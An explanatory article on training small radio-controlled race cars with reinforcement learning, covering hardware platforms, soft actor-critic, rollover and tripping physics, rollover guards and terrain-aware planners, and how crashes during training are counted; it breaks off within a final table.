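# Learning to Drive Fast on Real Small-Scale Cars: Crashes During Training and How They Are Reduced

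## How a small car learns to drive by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts to score higher next time. Mistakes do no physical damage in a game or simulation, but robotics researchers have also used the method on real cars, usually radio-controlled models about a tenth the size of a full-size car, which learn to lap a race track or cross rough ground at speed. At first these cars drive badly: they hit walls, get stuck, and roll over on rough ground, and someone may then have to set them upright and repair them. Much of the research aims to reduce these crashes while still producing fast driving.

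### The cars

The typical car is a modified hobby model. In *FastRLAP*, Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023) trained a Traxxas Slash 4×4 to lap indoor and outdoor courses from camera images. They replaced its motor because the ordinary kind stutters when the car starts from rest or steers sharply, and the stutter depends on the rotor's position, which the learning algorithm cannot observe. A forward-facing fisheye camera supplies small colour images. Indoors, a second camera tracks the car's movement, pointing at the ceiling so that bumping into an obstacle disrupts its tracking less. Outdoors, a GPS receiver tracks the movement instead. An onboard computer, an Nvidia Jetson, processes the images and drives the car, while a desktop workstation, connected wirelessly, does the heavier work of training. The car could mechanically reach nearly 30 m/s, but the researchers limited it to 3.5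 m/s indoors and 4.5 m/s outdoors.

Their choice of computer follows F1TENTH, a widely used open design recently renamed RoboRacer by its organisers, though most papers still use the old name. *Advancing Autonomous Racing* (Charles, Maghsoumi and Fallah, 2025) lists the standard parts: the same Traxxas chassis, a Jetson, a camera, an inertial measurement unit (IMU) that senses acceleration and rotation, and a lidar, which uses a laser to measure distances to the surroundings. More than 90 universities use the design's teaching materials, according to the RoboRacer foundation. Cars called F1TENTH vary somewhat, and the one in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) has a one-eighth-scale chassis.

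F1TENTH cars work best on smooth floors, while AutoRally and HOUND are built for rough ground. Goldfain, Drews and colleagues (2018), in *AutoRally*, describe the larger car they developed at Georgia Tech, which is one-fifth scale and a metre long, with a top speed of 90 km/h. They expected it to crash, so the aluminium box around the computer can take a 10 g impact from any angle, and the cheap plastic mounts that hold the box to the chassis snap at 8 g, before the box gives way. HOUND, from the University of Washington, is one-tenth scale and is meant to make off-road work affordable. Talia, Schmittle and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating HOUND*, compared its cost and sensors with those of AutoRally and F1TENTH. The table below combines their figures with the weights that Goldfain and colleagues give for AutoRally and F1TENTH.

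| Platform | Scale | Weight | Approximate cost | Setting | Main sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1TENTH / RoboRacer | 1:10 | 4.5 kg | $3,000 | Indoor | IMU, depth camera, lidar |
| AutoRally | 1:5 | 22 kg | $15,000 | Outdoor | IMU, two cameras, GPS |
| HOUND | 1:10 | 4 kg | $3,000 | Outdoor | IMU, depth camera, lidar, GPS |

### The learning loop

Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, describe training on such a car very simply. The policy, the rule that turns what the car senses into commands, is a neural network that starts with random values. The researchers let it drive, collect the experience, and use the experience to adjust the network until the car can get round the track. In FastRLAP one turn of the loop takes a tenth of a second and goes like this:

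1. The onboard computer reads the sensors and assembles the *state*: the last three camera images, the car's velocity, rotation and acceleration, the direction and distance to the next checkpoint on the course, and the previous command.
2. The policy turns the state into an *action*, which consists of a steering angle and a target speed.
3. The car moves, and the computer works out a *reward*, a single number that scores the result.
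4. The state, the action, the reward and the state that followed go into a store called the *replay buffer*.
5. Meanwhile a separate program draws random batches from the buffer, adjusts the networks, and sends the improved policy back to the car.

The policy requests a speed, and a fast conventional controller inside the motor electronics brings the wheels to that speed. The policy therefore never has to learn how much current a motor needs.

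Stachowicz and colleagues reward the car for speed-made-good, the part of its velocity that points at the next checkpoint. A car travelling at 4 m/s gets a reward of 4 if it heads straight towards the checkpoint and 2 if it heads sixty degrees away from that direction. They subtract penalties for colliding and for getting stuck. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) train an F1TENTH car entirely on its onboard processor. They instead reward progress along a reference line and penalise the car for leaving the track or coming close to leaving at a bad angle.

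A policy that chased only the next reward would accelerate into every corner. What it should maximise is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

$$\text{return} = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

FastRLAP sets the discount factor γ to 0.99. At ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away keeps about 37 per cent of its weight, so rewards earned after a corner can still influence how the car brakes before it.

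Nobody can observe the return at the moment of choosing an action, so a second network, the *critic*, estimates it. The critic's estimate Q(s, a) is the return that should follow from taking action *a* in state *s* and letting the policy drive from there on. Training rests on a consistency requirement, the Bellman update. The value of an action now should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

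$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

Here *s′* is the next state and *a′* the action the policy would choose there. In a made-up example, a car that holds 3 m/s towards its checkpoints forever has a return of 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300. If the critic currently estimates the next state's value at 280, the update moves the present estimate towards 3 + 0.99 × 280, or about 280. If instead the car rolls over and the run ends, there is no next state, so the second term vanishes and the estimate for that state and action drops towards zero or towards whatever penalty applies. Later updates carry the low value back one step at a time, so the critic is slow to associate a crash with the corner entry that caused it.

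Hildisch and colleagues speed up learning by updating over three steps at a time. In their simulator, the car completed its first laps in under ten minutes of training, compared with about twenty for the one-step version. After each failure, they also go back into the buffer and lower the rewards for the last few steps before it. This had little effect on average lap times but made the training runs more alike.

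Most of the work on these cars builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm in which the "actor" is the policy. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues designed it partly for physical robots, as described in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018). It is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from experience collected by earlier versions of the policy. The common alternatives discard old data and need new driving for nearly every update.

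The word "soft" refers to a bonus for randomness. A SAC policy does not output one steering angle. It outputs a range of them, more or less wide, and draws one at random, and the objective rewards it for keeping the range wide as well as for collecting reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\,|\,s_t))\right]$$

The term $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy's choice is, and α sets how much that counts against reward. The bonus keeps the car trying things. OpenAI's *Soft Actor-Critic*, a tutorial page, gives the Bellman target in the form that programmers use:

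$$y = r + \gamma(1-d)\left[\min_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'|s')\right]$$

The switch *d* equals 1 when the run has ended, which removes future rewards from the target, as in the rollover example. The target uses the lower of two critics' estimates, because a policy trained to maximise a single critic's estimate will find the places where that estimate is too high. After training, the car usually drives with the middle of the range instead of a random draw, which was there to make its driving deliberately more erratic during practice.

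### Why train on the real car

A simulated car can crash without damage, and a researcher can run thousands of copies at once. But the simulation has to be accurate about what matters at speed. Charles and colleagues name sensor noise and the interaction of tyre and road among the features that simulators often miss. Goldfain and colleagues, who built a simulator to go with AutoRally, acknowledge that its physics are not realistic, especially near the limit of grip, where a racing car spends much of its time. HOUND comes with BeamNG, a much more detailed commercial simulator. In tests against real driving, BeamNG predicted the car's motion at least as well as two simpler models, but Talia and colleagues checked this only on flat ground.

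Tyres make a large difference to lap times. Hildisch and colleagues ran the same conventional controller round the same 41-metre track on two sets of tyres, and its best lap was 10.41 seconds on the grippier set and 12.93 seconds on the more slippery one. Loose ground is harder to drive on because it changes from place to place. One of the outdoor courses in FastRLAP ran over leaves and sticks, where the car's response to steering depended heavily on its speed.

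Commands also take time to compute, transmit and carry out. In *Hardware Neural Control of CartPole and F1TENTH Race Car* (2024), the physical car executes commands calculated for its estimated state 80 milliseconds ahead. At 7 m/s, a speed that Hildisch and colleagues reached, a car travels more than half a metre in that time.

Training on the real car removes the mismatch between simulation and reality, because the data reflect the real tyres, ground and delays. Hildisch and colleagues argue for this approach partly because policies trained in simulation had consistently run slower on physical cars than the best conventional controllers.

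A real car collects experience only as fast as it can drive. One battery lasted Hildisch and colleagues between 20 and 33 minutes and yielded 10,000 to 19,000 steps. Haarnoja and colleagues write that algorithms of this general family can require millions of steps even for fairly simple tasks. At ten steps a second, one million steps would take about 28 hours of continuous driving and roughly 50 to 100 batteries. Real-car learners therefore have to learn as much as they can from the experience stored in the buffer. The workstation in FastRLAP manages around 800 policy updates a second, or 80 for every step the car takes. The onboard processor that Hildisch and colleagues use manages about three.

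Failures slow learning further. Goldfain and colleagues point out that most small research cars have chassis and sensor mounts that were not designed for repeated crashes. Talia and colleagues estimate that a car that rolled over every 100 metres on rough ground would roll 500 times in 50 kilometres, and that the repairs would end up costing more than rugged hardware. Even a harmless collision can stop the learning. A car with its nose against a wall collects the same useless experience until someone resets it, returning it to a state from which it can drive on. Stachowicz and colleagues automated the simpler resets by having the car reverse with random steering, but this doesn't work for a car on its roof.

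### Speed and safety pull against each other

On flat ground, a car can follow a bend of radius *R* only while v²/R stays below μg, where v is its speed, μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and floor, and g is the acceleration of gravity. Hildisch and colleagues put μ at about 1.01 for their better tyres and 0.75 for the slippery ones. For a bend of one metre radius, this simple formula gives a maximum speed of 3.1 m/s with the better tyres and 2.7 m/s with the slippery ones. The car gets round fastest just under this limit, but slides off if it goes slightly over.

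In *RACER*, a method for learning off-road driving with fewer crashes, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) picture the safe states as a region, with the fastest policy on its border. A policy that keeps well inside the region is safe but slow. Racing requires both safety and speed; the University of Central Florida's *roboracer f1tenth* page gives the competition's two objectives as avoiding collisions and minimising lap times.

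A finished controller could keep a chosen margin inside the border, but a learner does not know where the border is. It has no value for μ and no map of the bumps, only the contents of its buffer, which early on include little or no fast driving. Speed-made-good keeps rising until the car loses its grip, and the penalty arrives afterwards, so the reward provides no warning. Until the car has failed at 3 m/s, all the evidence from 2 m/s and 2.5 m/s suggests that 3 will be better. An ordinary learner therefore finds the border by crossing it, probably many times, since one rollover in a buffer of ten thousand steps changes the critic only slightly.

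A learning car can be called safe because its finished policy seldom crashes or because it seldom crashes while learning. Stachowicz and Levine complain that much earlier work addresses only one of these. Crashes during learning matter more on a real car than in simulation, because the real car has to survive them. A run can end with a safe policy after many crashes. On a tight indoor course, the FastRLAP car had no collisions in its last five laps but 126 over the whole run.

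A trained policy can still leave the track. Hildisch and colleagues tested each policy until it had completed twenty laps without leaving the track, and on one track a policy went off as many as five times before it reached twenty. The conventional controller never left the track, but its best lap was about a second slower than the policy's.

Stachowicz and Levine argue that making training safer also improves how the car drives afterward. In their view, failures disrupt learning, so a car that has fewer of them during training ends up faster.

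## How a fast car crashes and rolls over on rough ground

On a smooth track, many failures begin when the car slides wide in a bend and leaves the marked track or hits something beyond it. A car can also hit an obstacle without sliding because it turned too late, or get stuck with its nose against a wall or its wheels spinning in loose soil. On rough ground, the car can also roll over, and a small car may land on the sensors that stick out of its roof.

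Driving slowly does not prevent every failure. Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy*, point out that a vehicle can climb a steep hill of loose soil only if it reaches the bottom fast enough, and the ground there may be rough.

### Sliding or tipping

When a car turns, the ground pushes its tyres sideways, towards the inside of the bend. The push acts at ground level, while the centre of mass is at some height *H* above it, so the push also tends to rotate the car about its outer wheels. For a car of mass *m* with sideways acceleration *a*, this turning effect is *maH*. The car's weight, *mg*, works against it. The weight acts midway between the wheels, at a distance *T*/2 from the outer pair, where *T* is the track width, the distance between the left and right wheels. The inner wheels lift when

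$$maH > mg\,\frac{T}{2}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad a > \frac{gT}{2H}$$

The mass cancels, so only the car's proportions matter. Road-safety engineers call T/2H the static stability factor. The National Academies' *Vehicle Dynamics*, part of a US study of rollover ratings, compares this factor with the friction coefficient μ, since grip limits the sideways acceleration to μg. The car slides before it can tip unless μ is larger than T/2H.

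A one-tenth-scale car might have a track of 0.30 m and a centre of mass 0.10 m above the ground. Its stability factor would be 1.5, so it would tip at a lateral acceleration of 1.5 g, or 14.7 m/s². The better tyres that Hildisch and colleagues used, with μ about 1.01, start to slide at 9.9 m/s². On a flat bend of one metre radius, the car would slide at 3.1 m/s but tip only at 3.8 m/s, so it would slide rather than roll over.

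A real car tips somewhat earlier than the formula predicts because its body leans on the outer springs and tyres, which shifts the centre of mass towards the outer wheels and can also raise it. The National Academies committee considers it reasonable to expect a threshold 15 per cent lower, with large differences between vehicles. The example car's threshold would then still be about 12.5 m/s², well above its grip limit. The reduction can be much larger. The dimensions that Baxter and colleagues give for their full-size off-road vehicle work out at a factor of 0.95, but the threshold they found in practice was 0.51.

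Equipment on the roof also reduces the margin. Talia and colleagues put HOUND's factor at about 0.9. On the outdoor tiles, where they estimated μ at 0.65, the car would slide before it rolled, but with the better tyres on Hildisch's indoor floor it would roll. Goldfain and colleagues widened AutoRally's track by 3.8 cm, partly for stability, and fitted stiffer springs to reduce the lean.

A side slope lowers both limits. Suppose the car drives across a slope of angle φ and turns uphill, so that it tends to slide or tip downhill. Gravity already pulls it downhill with g sin φ and presses it against the ground with only g cos φ. Measuring the acceleration along the slope, the two conditions become

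$$\text{slides: } a > g(\mu\cos\phi - \sin\phi) \qquad \text{tips: } a > g\left(\frac{T}{2H}\cos\phi - \sin\phi\right)$$

On a 20-degree slope with μ at 0.75, the example car starts to slide at 3.6 m/s² instead of 7.4, and starts to tip at 10.5 m/s² instead of 14.7. It must take the bend much more slowly than on the flat, but it still slides before it tips. The two formulas are the same except that one uses μ where the other uses T/2H, so whichever limit is lower on the flat is also lower on any slope.

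### Tripping

By this calculation, the example car should never roll on a smooth surface, where friction limits the sideways force on the tyres to μ times the car's weight. When a wheel slides sideways into a rut, a root or a soft edge, the obstacle also pushes on the side of the wheel, and the force can rise far above that limit. Engineers call a rollover caused this way a tripped rollover.

Most rollovers of road vehicles are tripped. *NHTSA's NCAP Rollover Resistance Rating System* (Boyd), a paper from the US road-safety regulator, puts untripped rollovers at under five per cent. The proportions of ordinary cars help to explain this. Figures in *User's Guide and Program Description for a Tripped Roll Over Vehicle Simulation* (Rosenthal, Szostak and Allen, 1987) imply an average stability factor of about 1.3 for American cars of the time, while good dry tarmac offers a μ of around 0.9.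 Nobody has comparable statistics for model cars, but an off-road course has far more that can trip a car than a road does.

The sideways force must also last long enough to turn the car over. The National Academies committee notes that a vehicle can briefly exceed its tipping threshold without rolling, and that the larger the excess, the less time it takes to roll. Rosenthal and colleagues describe a simple calculation for a car that slides squarely into a kerb. The kerb stops the wheels, and the car's sideways momentum turns into rotation about them. To roll the car, this rotation must lift the centre of mass until it is directly above the wheels, after which the car falls over by itself.

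In the example car the centre of mass is 0.18 m from the outer wheels' contact with the ground, so it must rise from 0.10 m to 0.18 m. If all the sideways kinetic energy went into lifting it those 8 cm, a sideways speed of 1.3 m/s would be enough. The impact itself wastes much of the energy. With *d* for the 0.18 m, and with all the mass treated as if it sat at the centre, conservation of momentum gives

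$$v = \frac{d}{H}\sqrt{2g\,(d-H)}$$

or about 2.3 m/s. A real car needs more, because its mass is spread out and its suspension absorbs some of the blow. Still, a car travelling at 4.5 m/s, the outdoor limit in FastRLAP, reaches nearly that sideways speed when it slides with its body turned 30 degrees from its direction of travel.

Tripping makes the limit even harder for a car to learn by trial. The car may slide through the same bend ten times unharmed and roll on the eleventh because a wheel hits a root. The critic could not tell from the ten good runs that they were close to a rollover, unless the sensors detected the root and earlier experience had linked such obstacles with trouble.

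### How hard the car hits

A car that hits a wall at speed *v* is moving as fast as if it had fallen from a height of v²/2g. The table gives this height for three speeds, along with the kinetic energy of a 4 kg car like HOUND and of the 969 kg Polaris that Baxter and colleagues drove.

| Speed | Equivalent fall | Energy, 4 kg car | Energy, 969 kg vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.20 m | 8 J | 1,900 J |
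| 4.5 m/s | 1.03 m | 41 J | 9,800 J |
| 6.75 m/s | 2.32 m | 91 J | 22,100 J |

Raising a car's speed by half, from 4.5 to 6.75 m/s, more than doubles the height it would have to fall from to reach that speed. The damage depends on the stopping distance. Dividing the fall height by this distance gives the average deceleration in g, so a car that hits a wall at 4.5 m/s and stops within 2 cm undergoes about 50 g. To stay below the 10 g that AutoRally's computer box can take, it would need about 10 cm of crumpling, bending or sliding. Goldfain and colleagues chose 10 g because it exceeded anything their sensors had recorded at their track, including during rollovers and collisions with fixed objects.

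At equal speed, the full-size vehicle has about 240 times the kinetic energy of the small one. Small parts also withstand a given deceleration better. If every dimension of a car is halved, each bracket has a quarter of the cross-section but has to restrain only an eighth of the mass. Obstacles, however, stay the same size. A 5 cm root reaches half the height of the example car's centre of mass, while a root would have to be about 34 cm tall to reach half the height of the Polaris's.

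The full-size vehicle also carries a safety driver. Researchers can let a small car roll and then glue it back together, but with a person on board they stop well before the limit, which restricts what their experiments can show.

### HOUND's steering override

Talia and colleagues gave HOUND a rollover guard that runs all the time, whether a person or a program is driving. It is a simple safety filter, the kind of override that other researchers put around a learning policy. It takes the steering command on its way to the servo and changes it if the car looks likely to tip:

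1. From the wheel speed *v*, the steering angle δ and the wheelbase *L*, the guard works out the sideways acceleration the car would have if its tyres did not slip, v² tan δ / L.
2. It reverses this formula to find the largest steering angle that keeps the car below its tipping threshold, allowing for any side slope. It cuts larger commands down to that angle.
3. Tyres do slip, so the calculated limit is too strict. The user can add some slack, and the researchers added 30 per cent of the full steering angle.
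4. The inertial sensor measures the car's actual sideways and vertical acceleration and how fast it is rolling. If the ratio of sideways to vertical acceleration passes T/2H, a feedback controller straightens the steering by the smallest amount that should bring the ratio back down, and keeps adjusting until it does.

The permitted steering angle shrinks quickly as speed increases. In an example from Talia and colleagues, a steering angle of about 15 degrees at 3 m/s produces 1 g of sideways acceleration. At 6 m/s, an angle of under 4 degrees would produce the same acceleration.

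The guard tries to prevent rollovers by straightening the steering, and it never brakes. The servo can swing the wheels through 30 degrees in a tenth of a second, which changes the sideways acceleration about four times as fast as the hardest braking could. Braking in a bend also shifts weight onto the front tyres, which briefly tightens the turn and can itself cause a rollover. But straightening the steering makes the car run wide, and the guard has no information about what is in the car's path. The researchers rely on the operator to avoid collisions and on the guard to prevent rollovers, because the operator can see a wall coming but cannot feel the car begin to tip.

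The first tests of the guard used a small and a large car in the BeamNG simulator. The small car had extra tyre grip and a suspension that exaggerated its lean. Each car drove at a fixed speed and then steered fully to one side, 50 times on flat and on rough ground. With the guard on, no car rolled over in three of the four combinations of car and ground, even when the guard used only the calculated steering limit. In the fourth, the version with feedback had fewer rollovers than the limit alone. The cars kept at least 83 per cent of the cornering they could reach without the guard.

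In another simulated test, an automatic planner drove a tight course 50 times. It rolled the car an average of 2.28 times per run without the guard and never with it. It also finished slightly sooner with the guard, in 8.39 seconds rather than 8.76, even before any penalty for time lost in rollovers. The planner already penalized plans that approached the tipping limit, but the researchers had deliberately given it a friction value a third too low, which made it steer too hard. The test therefore showed that the guard can prevent rollovers when a planner is badly tuned. On a course with gentler turns, the same planner rolled the car only 0.16 times per run without the guard.

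The real HOUND then drove about 50 km and rolled three times, twice in 12 km of autonomous driving and once in 38 km under manual control. The only damage was to a plastic lidar mount that the researchers had designed to break. They never drove the real car with the guard off, so nobody knows how often it would have rolled without it. The car reached 7 or 8 m/s at times but averaged only 2.2 m/s, so the guard was probably not tested hard for much of the distance.

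Two tenths of a second before each of the three rollovers, the car's vertical acceleration was about 3.3 m/s² in the two autonomous cases and 0.75 m/s² in the manual one, compared with 9.8 m/s² for a car resting on level ground. The car was close to weightless and some or all of its wheels were probably in the air. Steering has no effect on a wheel that is off the ground.

The guard uses only the car's dimensions, wheel speed and inertial measurements, so it needs no map or friction estimate, but it can react to a bump only once the car is on it. It has little time to react on a small car, which rolled over about 3.5 times as quickly as the large one in the simulations.

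### Slowing down before the slope

A planner with a map can slow the car before it reaches difficult ground. In *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2023) built such a planner for a full-size Polaris RZR travelling at 7 to 10 m/s. Lidar and cameras map the height of the ground for 50 metres around the car. About 34 times a second, the planner generates 10,000 random sequences of speed and steering for the next five seconds, predicts the path each would produce across the map, and adds up the penalties for that path. It then combines the sequences, giving the most weight to those with the lowest penalties, and carries out the first part of the combined sequence.

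For every point on each path, the planner reads the side slope φ from the map and computes a rollover ratio:

$$RR = \frac{|v^2\kappa - g\sin\phi|}{\cos\phi}$$

Here κ is the curvature of the path, one divided by the radius of the bend. Despite its name, RR is an acceleration in m/s². It measures how hard the vehicle leans on its outer wheels. Han and colleagues give a half-track of 0.9 m and a centre of mass 1.3 m above the ground, so the inner wheels should lift when RR reaches 6.8 m/s². Each point where RR exceeds a chosen cap adds a large penalty to the path. The penalty also applies to all later points, because predictions are unreliable once a wheel has left the ground.

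Han and colleagues compared the planner with an expert driver and with a baseline that penalises only roll angles above 20 degrees. All three drove circles of 15 metres radius on a hill with a 10-degree slope. The expert stayed at or below an RR of about 6, where the vehicle was already slipping and tilting. The baseline went far beyond that, because the hill was never steep enough to trigger its penalty and so nothing limited its cornering speed. The researchers ran the baseline only in simulation because they thought it unsafe. They predicted that it would have rolled the real vehicle, which is likely but was not tested.

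On the real vehicle, the researchers raised the cap from 2 until the safety driver found the driving too risky, and stopped at 3.4, half the calculated tipping limit. According to the formula, this cap allows 8.7 m/s on the part of the circle where the slope helps the turn and 5.0 m/s where it hinders it. The expert also drove fastest where the slope helps and slowest where it hinders. The researchers tested caps of 4, 5 and 6 only in simulation. The real tests therefore show that the planner slows down in sensible places with a wide margin, but they don't test whether the formula gives the correct tipping limit.

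The planner treats ditches in a similar way, with the forces acting front to back. The front wheels must keep pressing on the ground so that the vehicle doesn't take off, but no harder than a set limit, so that it doesn't slam into the far bank. This accounts for most of the 22 per cent saving in time that Han and colleagues report. On a three-kilometre course full of ditches, the planner took 8 minutes 54 seconds and the baseline took 11 minutes 22 seconds, because the baseline slowed down fully for every ditch, however shallow. On a two-kilometre course, the planner was 33 seconds faster than the baseline in one direction, but in reverse it was 13 seconds slower and needed a human intervention. It had slowed down because it predicted that the vehicle would take off at the top of a steep hill, and the vehicle lost momentum and began to stall.

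Besides the vehicle's dimensions, the method needs an accurate map of the ground, which the sensors often cannot see in time. The far side of a ditch stays hidden until the vehicle is almost there, so the planner brakes sharply, whereas the expert, who knew the course, had slowed earlier. Han and colleagues also warn that rock beds have too much fine detail for the method and that it does not predict impact forces. Both limits matter for tripping, which depends mostly on fine detail in the ground and on impacts.

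### Measuring how close the vehicle is to falling over

Baxter and colleagues also found a flaw in planners that limit sideways acceleration. Many of these planners use a simplified model in which the vehicle lies flat against the local slope and its tyres produce at most μ times the load on them. In this model, the sideways acceleration, corrected for the slope, can never exceed μg. If μ is below the vehicle's tipping threshold, the planner will not predict a rollover for any steering command at any steady speed, so the limit has no effect. A rule against lifting a wheel has the same flaw because it is equivalent to the limit in this model. At their test site, they estimated μ at 0.4, below the vehicle's threshold of 0.51, so the rollover constraint in the older planner they used for comparison could have no effect.

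The simplified model leaves out bumps, which could still make the vehicle roll over. Han and colleagues' planner has no tyre model, so its cap can still take effect on slippery ground, but it too assumes that the vehicle tilts exactly as the mapped ground does.

The replacement predicts the vehicle's bouncing, pitching and rolling by modelling a separate spring and damper at each wheel. It also drops the rule against lifting wheels, since wheels often skip over ruts harmlessly. At each moment, it calculates the energy still needed to tip the vehicle over, which is the vehicle's weight multiplied by how much higher its centre of mass would have to rise to balance over the wheels on one side. On level ground, the Polaris's centre of mass would have to rise about 26 cm, and the vehicle reaches this balance point at a roll of about 44 degrees. The planner heavily penalises any path on which the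 remaining energy approaches zero. It tries many random steering sequences for the next four seconds, just over 200,000 in the researchers' timing tests, and chooses the one with the lowest penalty.

Baxter and colleagues ran 9,900 simulations at 5 to 10 m/s, split between the two planners. The car rolled over less often with the energy-based planner wherever the difference was larger than the uncertainty. That planner had the higher success rate in 52 per cent of the comparisons and the lower in 8 per cent. Part of its advantage could have come from its finer map of the ground, so they repeated the runs with identical maps, and the car still rolled over less often with it. Near 10 m/s both planners usually failed.

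The real trials were much gentler, at 4 to 5.5 m/s on the easiest of the three routes. Each planner drove 24 times and neither rolled the vehicle, so the evidence that the energy-based planner prevents rollovers comes only from the simulations. The one failure came with the older planner at 5 m/s, when the vehicle bounced along a rough ridge, slid left, missed the next turn and headed for some trees until the safety driver took over. One failure in 24 runs against none in 24 is no evidence of a difference in failure rate. The energy-based planner did hold a more consistent line, which suggests that predicting the bounces helps with steering.

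It also needs far more information than HOUND's guard. The researchers measured the vehicle's mass, inertia, springs and dampers, surveyed the hill with a drone beforehand, and tracked the vehicle's position by satellite to within about 4 cm. They smoothed the map over roughly 30 cm, which would blur a narrow root or rut. In the model, the ground pushes each wheel upwards through the suspension and sideways only through the tyre's grip, so a wheel that slides into a kerb rises but meets no extra sideways resistance. The planner controlled only the steering, and the speed was fixed in advance. Baxter and colleagues acknowledge that at high speed there may be no steering that prevents a rollover, and that the vehicle should then slow down.

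## How failures during training are counted

A training-time failure is a crash, a rollover or another defined breach while the policy is still learning. To compare two methods by their failures, researchers must choose which events to count, how the car detects them, and how to adjust for how much the car drove under each method. These choices can change which method looks safer, and by how much.

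### Counts and rates

The simplest measure is the total number of failures in a training run. When Stachowicz and Levine trained a simulated car on flat ground, it failed 287 times on average with plain SAC and 69 times with RACER. A count like this means little without its exposure, the amount of driving in which the failures happened. Here both methods drove for 250,000 steps. With *N* failures in *T* steps,

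$$\text{failure rate} = \frac{N}{T}, \qquad \text{steps per failure} = \frac{T}{N}$$

SAC therefore failed once every 871 steps and RACER once every 3,623. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, as on the real FastRLAP car, SAC failed about every minute and a half and RACER about every six minutes.

Exposure can also be a distance or a number of laps. The choice matters when one car is faster than the other, because

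$$\text{distance per failure} = \text{average speed} \times \text{time per failure}$$

A car that crawls may go a long time between failures and still cover little ground.

In FastRLAP, a person drives one slow lap of the course before training, and the learner uses the data from it. In the appendix to their preprint, Stachowicz and colleagues compare the full system with a version that lacks this lap on Indoor-C, a tight indoor course. The full system had 126 collisions and the other version had 206, or 1.6 times as many. Per lap, the full system had 2.74 collisions and the other version had 22.89, more than eight times as many. The version without the slow lap completed only nine laps, compared with 46 for the full system, so its higher rate per lap partly reflects its slower learning. At their median lap times of 13 seconds for the full system and 65 for the other version, the two would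 have driven for about the same total time, so the difference per minute of driving was probably much closer to 1.6 times.

Scaling a failure count up to a longer run assumes that the failure rate stays constant. Stachowicz and Levine ran one competing method for 25,000 steps, by which point they judged that it had stopped improving, and scaled its count up to 250,000 steps. The assumption would usually be wrong for a car that is still learning.

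Small counts are also imprecise. Some of the policies that Hildisch and colleagues trained completed 20 test laps without leaving the track, but this does not rule out a violation rate of about one lap in seven. If laps are independent, a policy that leaves the track on 14 per cent of them would still complete 20 clean laps about one time in twenty.

### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | What it leaves out |
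|---|---|
| Cumulative failures | The amount of driving, and how bad each failure was |
| Failures above a set speed | Slow failures, including those that need a person |
| Collisions per lap | How long the laps took |
| Steps or distance per failure | When in training the failures happened |
| Boundary violations | Whether the car hit anything |
| Human interventions | Crashes from which the car recovered by itself |
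| Time to the first clean lap | All failures after that lap |

On full-size cars, the usual distance measure is miles per failure or per intervention.

For their real car, Stachowicz and Levine list failures above 2 m/s separately, because these could damage it. In the total, a crash at 4.5 m/s counts the same as one at 2 m/s. The separate figure does not include a car that tips over at 1.5 m/s, although someone still has to set it upright.

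Reporting medians can also hide failures. Stachowicz and colleagues list mean collisions per lap over training as one of their measures, but the preprint's main tables give medians, mostly for the last five laps, and the means appear only in the appendix. On Indoor-A, a 70-metre loop of corridors, the median for the last five laps was zero and the mean was two, so the car had ten collisions in those five laps, all of them in one or two laps.

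### How a car detects its own failures

FastRLAP records a collision when the car's sideways acceleration passes a threshold, and treats the car as stuck when it has moved less than half a metre in three seconds. The test for being stuck leaves some margin, since even at 0.5 m/s, the slowest speed the policy can request, the car would travel 1.5 metres in that time.

Hard cornering can trigger the first test even without a collision. On the better tyres that Hildisch and colleagues used, cornering alone can produce nearly 10 m/s², so a threshold below that would cause false alarms. A higher threshold would miss gentle contact, such as a scrape along a wall. A head-on crash mostly slows the car rather than pushing it sideways, so the system may register it only three seconds later, when the car counts as stuck.

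Impacts are also short. A car that hits a wall at 4.5 m/s and stops within 2 cm takes about nine milliseconds to stop, so a detector that took one reading every tenth of a second would usually miss the impact. The same detector could overcount long contact, recording half a second of scraping as five collisions unless the software merges them.

Detection errors affect the driving as well as the failure count, because each detection triggers a penalty and a recovery move. False alarms in fast bends would train the car to corner slowly. If the detector missed scrapes, the penalty would do little to train the car to stay off the wall.

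On a marked track, the car can compare its estimated position with a map. Hildisch and colleagues record a boundary violation when the centre of the rear axle leaves the track. The outer wheels can therefore cross the line without a violation, and a violation can occur without a collision because there is some space between the track and the barriers. Most violations after training occurred when the car cut a corner slightly.

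During training, a safety filter also ends the attempt when the car points too far from the direction of the reference line. The permitted angle widens after a clean lap and narrows after a boundary violation. A count of the filter's interventions would therefore mean different things at different stages of training.

The filter also misses one kind of crash. *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* (2026) points out that a fast car can slide out of a corner while staying parallel to the reference line, so its heading doesn't show that it is about to crash. The researchers had a person monitor the training instead.

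In RACER's simulations, a failure means that the car is upside down. The simulated ground is endless, either flat or bumpy, and has no walls, so the 287 and 69 failures are all rollovers. FastRLAP's 126 failures on Indoor-C are collisions from which the car recovered without help. Comparing the two systems by these numbers would make no sense.

### How FastRLAP's first lap became slower

The FastRLAP preprint reports how long the car took to complete its first lap, with or without collisions. On Indoor-C this was 117 seconds. In the conference version, Stachowicz and colleagues instead report the time to the first lap without a collision, which was 7.27 minutes, nearly four times as long. The best lap times are the same in both versions, so the results almost certainly come from the same runs.

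The table gives both measures for five versions of the system on Indoor-C, with the total collisions from the preprint's appendix.

| Version | First lap (min) | First clean lap (min) | Total collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.0 | 7.3 | 126 |
| Image network trained on general photographs | 0.8 | 10.1 | 168 |
| No pre-training | 3.9 | 10.3 | 174 |
| Position estimate instead of images | 4.6 | 11.1 | 190 |
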